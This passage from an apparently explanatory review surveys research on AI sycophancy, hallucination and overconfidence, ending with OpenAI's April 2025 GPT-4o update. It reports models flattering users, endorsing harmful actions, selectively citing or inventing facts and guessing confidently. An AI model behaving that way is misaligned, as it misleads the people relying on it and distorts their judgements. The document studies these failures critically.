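They offer two possible reasons for the link between warmth and error. People often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they are being kind, so a model that imitates warm writing may learn both habits. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, and the new examples may have strengthened what the models learned then. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it started with finished assistants, so repeating it with base models would help.

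## Experiments on false and overconfident answers

Assistants also give false answers when the user has not hinted at a view. They may repeat a common mistake, or invent a date they never learned. Researchers have changed the training text, the demonstrations and the rewards separately to find out how much training for imitation and training for approval each contribute to these errors.

### Falsehoods in the training text

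TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided early evidence that language models copy people's mistakes. Models often repeated the misconceptions that its 817 questions invite. A test like this cannot show whether models copy a misconception because it appears more often than the correct answer, as some do, or because the people who hold it usually all make the same mistake.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated these properties by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem was solved once correctly and once incorrectly, so right and wrong solutions were equally common. The errors were random in one version of the training text, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

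The outcome measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would be misleading, because the wrong answers may be split among many forms. If an error could take 12 forms, such a model would assign a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one, so the correct solution would be more likely in every comparison.

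A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of comparisons with random errors and 48.8% of comparisons with the false rule. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, at 54–57% and 49–51%. The correct solution therefore had a modest advantage over random errors but none over a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons.

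Consistency doesn't fully explain the results. With another false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, the correct answer had a share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Even so, the main result fits the earlier theory about majority votes, in which errors cancel out only if they are scattered. A popular misconception is more like a consistent false rule than like random errors, so imitation alone does little to train a model to reject it.

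A model trained on text with no falsehoods can still produce false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern predicts. A model with well-calibrated text probabilities must produce false statements about such facts at a rate of at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a calibrated model assigns some probability to those. The training text gives no way to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so most of the unseen statements the model produces are false.

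In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem with very simple models trained only on true statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the model less calibrated, which reduced false statements by up to 40%.

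### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

In supervised fine-tuning, demonstrators also state facts that the model can only guess, a problem that Gao's theoretical argument predicted. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the effect on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the base model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts.

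The copies learned unknown facts slowly. Stopping training after 5 to 10 passes through the data left most of these facts unlearned and did little harm. After 50 passes, the copies had memorised them all and were less accurate on other questions. One copy was trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes.

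Accuracy may have fallen because the model forgot facts as it memorised new ones, an explanation that other researchers have since proposed. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the model had learned to guess.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give more direct evidence of guessing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When every demonstration gave the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the demonstrations used "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to questions at random, the model's abstentions were unrelated to how familiar the test questions were.

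In a multiple-choice version, the researchers used only B and C as the answers to unfamiliar training questions, and the model defaulted to B and C on unfamiliar test questions. A model's behaviour when it lacks knowledge therefore depends heavily on the example answers it was trained on for questions it could not answer.

### Removing claims the model cannot recall

A typical demonstration is longer than a trivia answer and mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, developed a method called Recall Rewrite that edits such answers claim by claim. They applied it to 3,468 crowdsourced conversations and used the results to fine-tune Qwen3 4B, a small Chinese base model. The method has four steps:

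1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each example answer into separate claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. It compares these answers with the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
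4. It rewrites the example without the unknown claims. If too little is left, the new example declines to answer.

If an answer named the river under a village bridge and the year the bridge opened, the year might be removed while the river's name stayed. About 79% of the factual claims passed the test.

Becker and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained on the original answers. They asked both models to write biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and descriptions of 500 varied subjects from a test called WildHalu. Other models then checked each claim against Wikipedia or web searches. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

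| | Biographies, original answers | Biographies, Recall Rewrite | WildHalu, original answers | WildHalu, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 | 2 | 55 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Unsupported claims (approximate) | 9,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,200 |

The new model made far fewer unsupported claims, but it also gave users less correct information. For biographies, it is better overall if an unsupported claim does more than about a third as much harm as a supported claim does good. For the WildHalu subjects, which both models knew more about, the harm would have to be more than about one and a half times the good.

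Most of the refusals concerned people or things that the other model had described falsely, though the new model also refused to describe some well-known WildHalu subjects. It was also more cautious on a separate test in which half of the questions were about things that do not exist. It refused 79.1% of these, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary model. However, about 37% of its refusals were to questions that had an answer, compared with 32% for the ordinary model.

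The comparison above changes several things at once, including the number of refusals in the training data. In a more controlled experiment, Becker and colleagues used the same questions each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the proportion of known claims in the answers. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the model's biographical claims were supported, and it refused 214 requests. When half were known, 39.5% were supported and it refused 13 requests. When none were known, 39.1% were supported and it refused 4.

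All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. Examples of refusal seem to work only if the other examples stay within the model's knowledge, which fits Kang and colleagues' result about randomly placed "I don't know" answers. The experiment did not control for the number of claims per answer, which was higher on average in the answers with only known claims.

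Simpler remedies did not work. After fine-tuning on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset, only 34.4% of the model's biographical claims were supported. The figure was 34.0% after training the model on its own answers, probably because those answers already contained guesses.

Later training did help in another model family, OLMo 3. The share of supported claims in its biographies was 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after training with verifiable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then to 229. On the WildHalu subjects, the share of supported claims hardly changed. Preference training can therefore reduce some of the false claims that remain after imitation, but Becker and colleagues did not test whether combining it with their method would help further.

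### Calibration before and after training on rewards

Training for approval could still make a model more confident without making it less accurate. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards its calibration was much worse, but its average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%.

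A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model cannot distinguish between two kinds of question. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The penalty for predicting text is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Now suppose that training instead awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one:

choosing A 60% of the time: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average

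always choosing A: 0.60 points on average

The reward pushes the model towards always choosing A. Its probabilities then imply complete confidence, although it is right only 60% of the time. This happens even if every mark is accurate and no human rater is involved.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence in a way that also works for longer answers. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, but many of the finished assistants were overconfident.

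They also compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version also trained on preference data. Reasoning step by step can also worsen calibration. It made base models underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was usually right but did not come up often enough to reflect that.

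These results are compatible with the evidence that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to state guesses as facts, because the two kinds of study measure different things. The model in the bridge example would count as well calibrated by the repeated-question method, even though each user would see only an unhedged guess.

Several studies from 2026 compare training methods using calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports an error of 3.4 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model and 13.5 after reinforcement learning on the same data. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and the additional round slightly reduced its error. The comparison shows that imitation can restore calibration, but gives no evidence that the additional reinforcement learning damaged it.

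*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the error to about 7 points on common-sense questions and about 4 on content moderation. Reinforcement learning made the models about 3% more accurate on average than fine-tuning did, but left most of their confidence values close to 100%.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that imitation training (supervised fine-tuning) can itself make calibration worse, especially when the test material differs from the training examples. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning weakened a Qwen model's ability to predict, before starting work, which mathematics problems it would solve. When the researchers paired a problem the model went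 on to solve with one it failed, the original model was more confident about the solved problem 59% of the time. The figure was 53% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks. After reinforcement learning, then, the model tended to be more confident about the problems it failed.

These 2026 studies used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so a reward can harm calibration or leave it poor even when it doesn't depend on human approval. To attribute poor calibration to approval, researchers have to show that preference-based rewards favour confidence itself.

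### Reward models that favour stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On common-sense questions, two models gave a wide range of scores before preference training and mostly high scores afterwards.

The researchers then added random confidence scores to pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the test had marked that answer as the better or the worse of its pair. They also chose the worse answer much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one.

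Because the two copies were otherwise identical, differences in quality cannot explain the preference. However, the experiment tested reward models, not human raters. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have been applying a more general tendency to score confident language higher.

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first changes the reward model. They train it further on answers with added confidence scores, so that high confidence raises the reward of an answer that people preferred and lowers the reward of one they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

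new reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average covers recent answers, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a total reward of 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence only when an answer is better than its recent average, and low confidence when it is worse.

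The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions when it answered without reasoning first. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 | 58.2% |
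| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 55.7% |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 4.6 | 58.4% |

Both corrections reduced the calibration error without reducing accuracy. They did not make confidence a better guide to which answers were right, so the improvement came mostly from stating lower confidence overall.

Leng and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their claim that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse. When this model answered without reasoning, its calibration error fell on four of the six tests. On the common-sense questions, accuracy rose by almost five points, which would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model also became slightly more confident.

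Neither correction uses the true answers. Both treat an answer as good if people preferred it or the reward model scored it highly. If raters share a misconception, the corrected training could still teach the model to be confident about it. (Later work rewards confidence that matches checked answers.)

A model can be overconfident in this way and also defer to users. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

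### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of marking tests encourages models to guess. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs k points, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × k

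If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess made with 30% confidence is worth 0.3 points on average, which is better than the zero for abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Any, if the model abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

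Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being right, is above t. A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) This is the decision threshold from the first section in another form. A wrong answer loses 3 points and withholding a right one gives up 1, so the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1).

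They examined ten popular tests. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit. OpenAI's article about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives an example of how this affects comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time and abstained on 52%.

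o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. Even the more cautious model would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

Kang and colleagues had already shown that using a scoring rule as a training reward can make a model guess. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, because a guess had a chance of being right. When abstaining earned 0, answering was worthwhile only above 60% confidence, and the model increasingly abstained.

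A program can calculate this reward from a list of correct answers, so training can encourage guessing even when there is no human to please. Replacing human raters with verifiable rewards would not remove the pressure to guess if the program gave wrong answers and abstentions the same score.

Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive but do not measure how strongly it affects commercial models. A test influences a model only if developers use it in training or use its scores to choose between versions. Developers can also produce models that abstain often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini and OLMo 3 do, even though most public tests give no credit for abstaining.

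Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. In the mole example, the penalty for wrongly saying that the mole is harmless would be 100. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

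## Experiments on people who take advice from agreeable AI

An agreeable or overconfident answer does harm when somebody believes it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, paid evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models trained for approval. Those evaluators were checking a model's work, whereas people who ask for advice have a problem of their own and often hope for a particular answer. Several experiments from 2024 to 2026 tested how agreeable AI affects people seeking advice.

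### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, compared 11 models with human advisers. (Cheng also led the ELEPHANT study.) The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently. They used three collections of text:

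- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply, nearly always a popular one from Reddit
- 2,000 Reddit posts about a dispute in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

The main measure was the share of replies that endorsed the user's action, out of all replies that explicitly endorsed or disapproved of it. On the disputes, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where people had decided against the writer. On the harmful actions, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%.

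The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and press reports such as The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeat this, but the gap is in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of replies that took a stance. The models did so in 87% on average, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. The 49 is probably the average of this gap and the figures from the other two collections, 51% and 47%.

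Most replies took no explicit stance, and the main measure leaves them out. Based on counts in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% of all replies to the requests for advice, compared with about 12% for people, and disapproved in about 3%, compared with about 19% for people. So the models differ from people at least as much in how rarely they object as in how often they approve. Popular Reddit comments may also be blunter than a friend's advice.

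### Effects on people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their past to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

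| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
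| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined answers to three questions, about apologising, making things better and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, willingness to repair was about 10% lower after a sycophantic conversation, and participants' belief that they were right was about 25% higher.

The effects on these two judgements were about the same whether or not the reply had a friendlier style, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. Participants rated the reply more highly when they thought a person had written it, but trusting the AI less did not protect them from its influence. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain why participants became less willing to apologise.

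The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences in the table could therefore come from agreement making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The live conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and nobody had established who was right. The imagined disputes give better evidence that agreeable replies worsen judgement, because in those disputes the agreeable reply moved people away from a verdict that others had reached independently.

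Cheng and other researchers have since compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one or the other. After a single conversation, those who used the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism produced some of the earlier effect, although the two studies asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral condition in the earlier study because people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. If participants did so here, the comparison would understate the effect of agreement.

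### Political opinions and self-image

Similar effects appear when people discuss politics with chatbots. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants gave their position on an issue such as gun control and said how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot.

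Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect. The agreeable version also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, and consistently preferred the agreeable one.

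Political questions often have no agreed right answer, so a rise in certainty is not in itself a mistake, but it is more worrying when it comes from one-sided facts. Rathje and colleagues found that such facts drove the change in attitudes and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. An assistant that stopped complimenting users but still chose facts to suit them might be less enjoyable to talk to and just as misleading.

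### Examples that fit the user's guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied one-sided evidence with a task that has a right answer. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. An AI (GPT-5.1) then showed them another example, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two.

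If the AI responds to that guess with 8-10-12, the guess looks much better than it is. Among the even numbers up to 20, there are only 8 sequences that go up by two, like 8-10-12, but 1,000 ways to pick three even numbers in order, with repeats allowed. If the AI drew its example at random from all those that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would have a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Someone who had thought the two rules equally likely should then be 99.2% sure of the narrow one. The calculation is correct for a random example, but it doesn't apply here because the AI chose its example to match the guess.

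Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples teach people nothing on average. Suppose that users state each hypothesis h as often as they believe it, and that the AI draws an example d from the hypothesis they state. The average belief in h afterwards is

Σ_d [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

The part in brackets is Bayes' rule, and the last p(d) is the chance of seeing that example. The two p(d) terms cancel, which leaves the users' initial belief. If users give the true rule a 10% chance at first, they still give it 10% on average after any number of examples. But individual users grow steadily more certain of one hypothesis or another.

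The experiment compared several ways of choosing the examples, all of which followed the true rule:

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary version became more confident, although 94% of them finished with the wrong rule. Random examples made people much less confident, which was appropriate because most of that group was still wrong. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess, but the missing ratings are too few to explain the 57-point fall in confidence.

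Another group used a version instructed to praise them and make them feel intelligent. This group found the rule 11.8% of the time, so flattery was no worse than the ordinary model's choice of examples. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may take a stated guess as a request for examples that illustrate it. Ordinary GPT-5.1 may therefore not have been trying to please anyone in this task, though the effect on the user is the same.

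### Why a rational user can still be misled

A user who reasons perfectly can become almost certain of something false, according to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated a user who wants to know which of two statements is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and who starts out thinking both equally likely. Each round has four steps:

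1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot finds two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the user's opinion, and invents it if necessary.
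4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To go from even odds to 99% confidence, a user must hear 12 more facts on one side than on the other. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is less than 1%. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, because the first opinion they happened to voice determined the rest of the conversation. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

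One possible remedy is to prevent the chatbot from inventing facts. It can still choose between two true ones. If the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. If the user voices the true opinion, they hear a misleading fact only when both point that way, which has a probability of 0.4² = 16%. For a user whose confidence in the falsehood is p, the chance that the next fact supports it is therefore

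0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This exceeds one half once p is above about 71%. After three misleading facts at the start, the user is at 77%, so the next true fact is more likely to mislead than to correct. In the simulations, a chatbot limited to true facts produced false certainty less often than one that could invent facts, but more often than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who had been warned how sycophantic replies work, but not how often the chatbot gives them. This user estimated that rate along with the truth. The warning made false certainty much rarer. When most replies were sycophantic, the user noticed the pattern and discounted what the chatbot reported. When 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, however, false certainty remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The user correctly inferred that some replies were informative, kept learning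 from all of them, and was sometimes misled by chance.

Combining the two remedies, warning the user and limiting the chatbot to true facts, did not eliminate the problem either. The chatbot limited to true facts misled a warned user more than the one that invented facts, probably because selective use of real facts is harder to detect. Some of the remaining increases were small, but a small increase could affect many people if an assistant has hundreds of millions of users.

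The researchers regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist an agreeable chatbot, but that limit holds only for people who have no other source of information. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas a real user can ask a doctor or read a newspaper. The simulation shows that false certainty does not require wishful thinking, but it can't measure how common the problem is.

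### How people judge an assistant's reliability

The warned user in the simulation uses the chatbot's replies to work out how far to trust it. Real readers are not very good at this. In Steyvers and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' answers with the usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Their estimates had a larger calibration error than the models' own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. The models were already overconfident on these questions, and readers overestimated their accuracy even more.

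A plausible reason is that people respond to the quality of the writing. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, argues that users take fluency, politeness and coherence as signs of competence. An explanation can have all three whether or not it is correct.

People sometimes notice when an assistant is just agreeing with them. In Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they suggested. They had to use the model on the first question and could choose whether to use it on the other two. Of those with ordinary ChatGPT, 94% used the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 58% of those with the agreeable version. Self-reported trust rose in the first group and fell in the second.

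This seems to contradict the other studies, in which people trusted agreeable AI more, but Carro's experiment differed from them. Her participants wanted a fact, so an assistant that repeated their guess about Napoleon didn't help them. Someone describing a quarrel may want support as well as information, and can't easily check the advice. Carro also showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic version, the fall in self-reported trust was statistically significant only for those who saw the answers.

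The studies also used different comparisons. Carro compared an agreeable AI with an ordinary assistant that would often supply the right answer, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a critical AI. People could easily trust an agreeable AI more than a critical one but less than a competent one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

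Carro acknowledges that her version's agreement was highly exaggerated, and its manner may have mattered as much as its content. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people in which agreement increased trust when the model's tone was neutral, but reduced it when the model was also full of compliments, because the model then seemed less authentic. If this holds generally, developers who remove only the obvious flattery could make the remaining agreement more persuasive.

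Carro's result is also less secure than the large difference suggests. She rejected 70 of her 170 participants, some because they had not followed instructions and others because the custom model had not been sycophantic. Following the model's answers was also a poor sign of trust. Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic model throughout and never saw the correct answers, 15 said afterwards that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

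### Intentions, decisions and longer use

Carro recorded what people did with an answer, and Batista and Griffiths checked whether people found the rule. Most of the other results are ratings. Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to apologise but did not give them the chance to do so. Their closest measure of behaviour was the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The difference is substantial, but no one received the messages, and it is easier to write to an imaginary relative than to face a real one.

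Most of these experiments also lasted less than an hour. The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues ran for three weeks in early 2026 and began with 1,400 people. Some were assigned to a group without AI. The rest had 12 conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, on topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

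Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views, less intellectually humble or more likely to think they were better than average. People were more certain only in comparison with those who used the challenging version. This is further evidence that the choice of comparison explains some of the effects in the shorter studies, though the effects may also differ between personal advice and politics.

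People who used the sycophantic version did, however, feel more understood by it as the weeks went on, and reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. They became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent no less time with other people.

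The trial may understate the effects of commercial assistants, because its chatbots had no memory of previous conversations. In the experiments described earlier, models agreed more with users when given profiles of them. The trial also doesn't show whether the advice led to worse decisions, because it mainly measured people's feelings and inclinations rather than how their choices turned out.

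## Evidence from assistants in public use

Most of the agreeable chatbots in these experiments behaved that way because researchers had instructed them to. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released an agreeable chatbot to a service with 500 million weekly users, then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

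The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later with more technical detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

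Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing rewards score a correction 0.15 points higher than an agreeing answer, and that each of two changes shifts the gap 0.1 points towards agreement. With either change alone, the correction still scores 0.05 higher, but with both, the agreeing answer scores 0.05 higher, and by the amplification theorem training makes agreement more common. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

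OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small trial with real users (an A/B test), people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This trial therefore measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would probably do well in it.

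The only warning came from the staff who try out each model by hand. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

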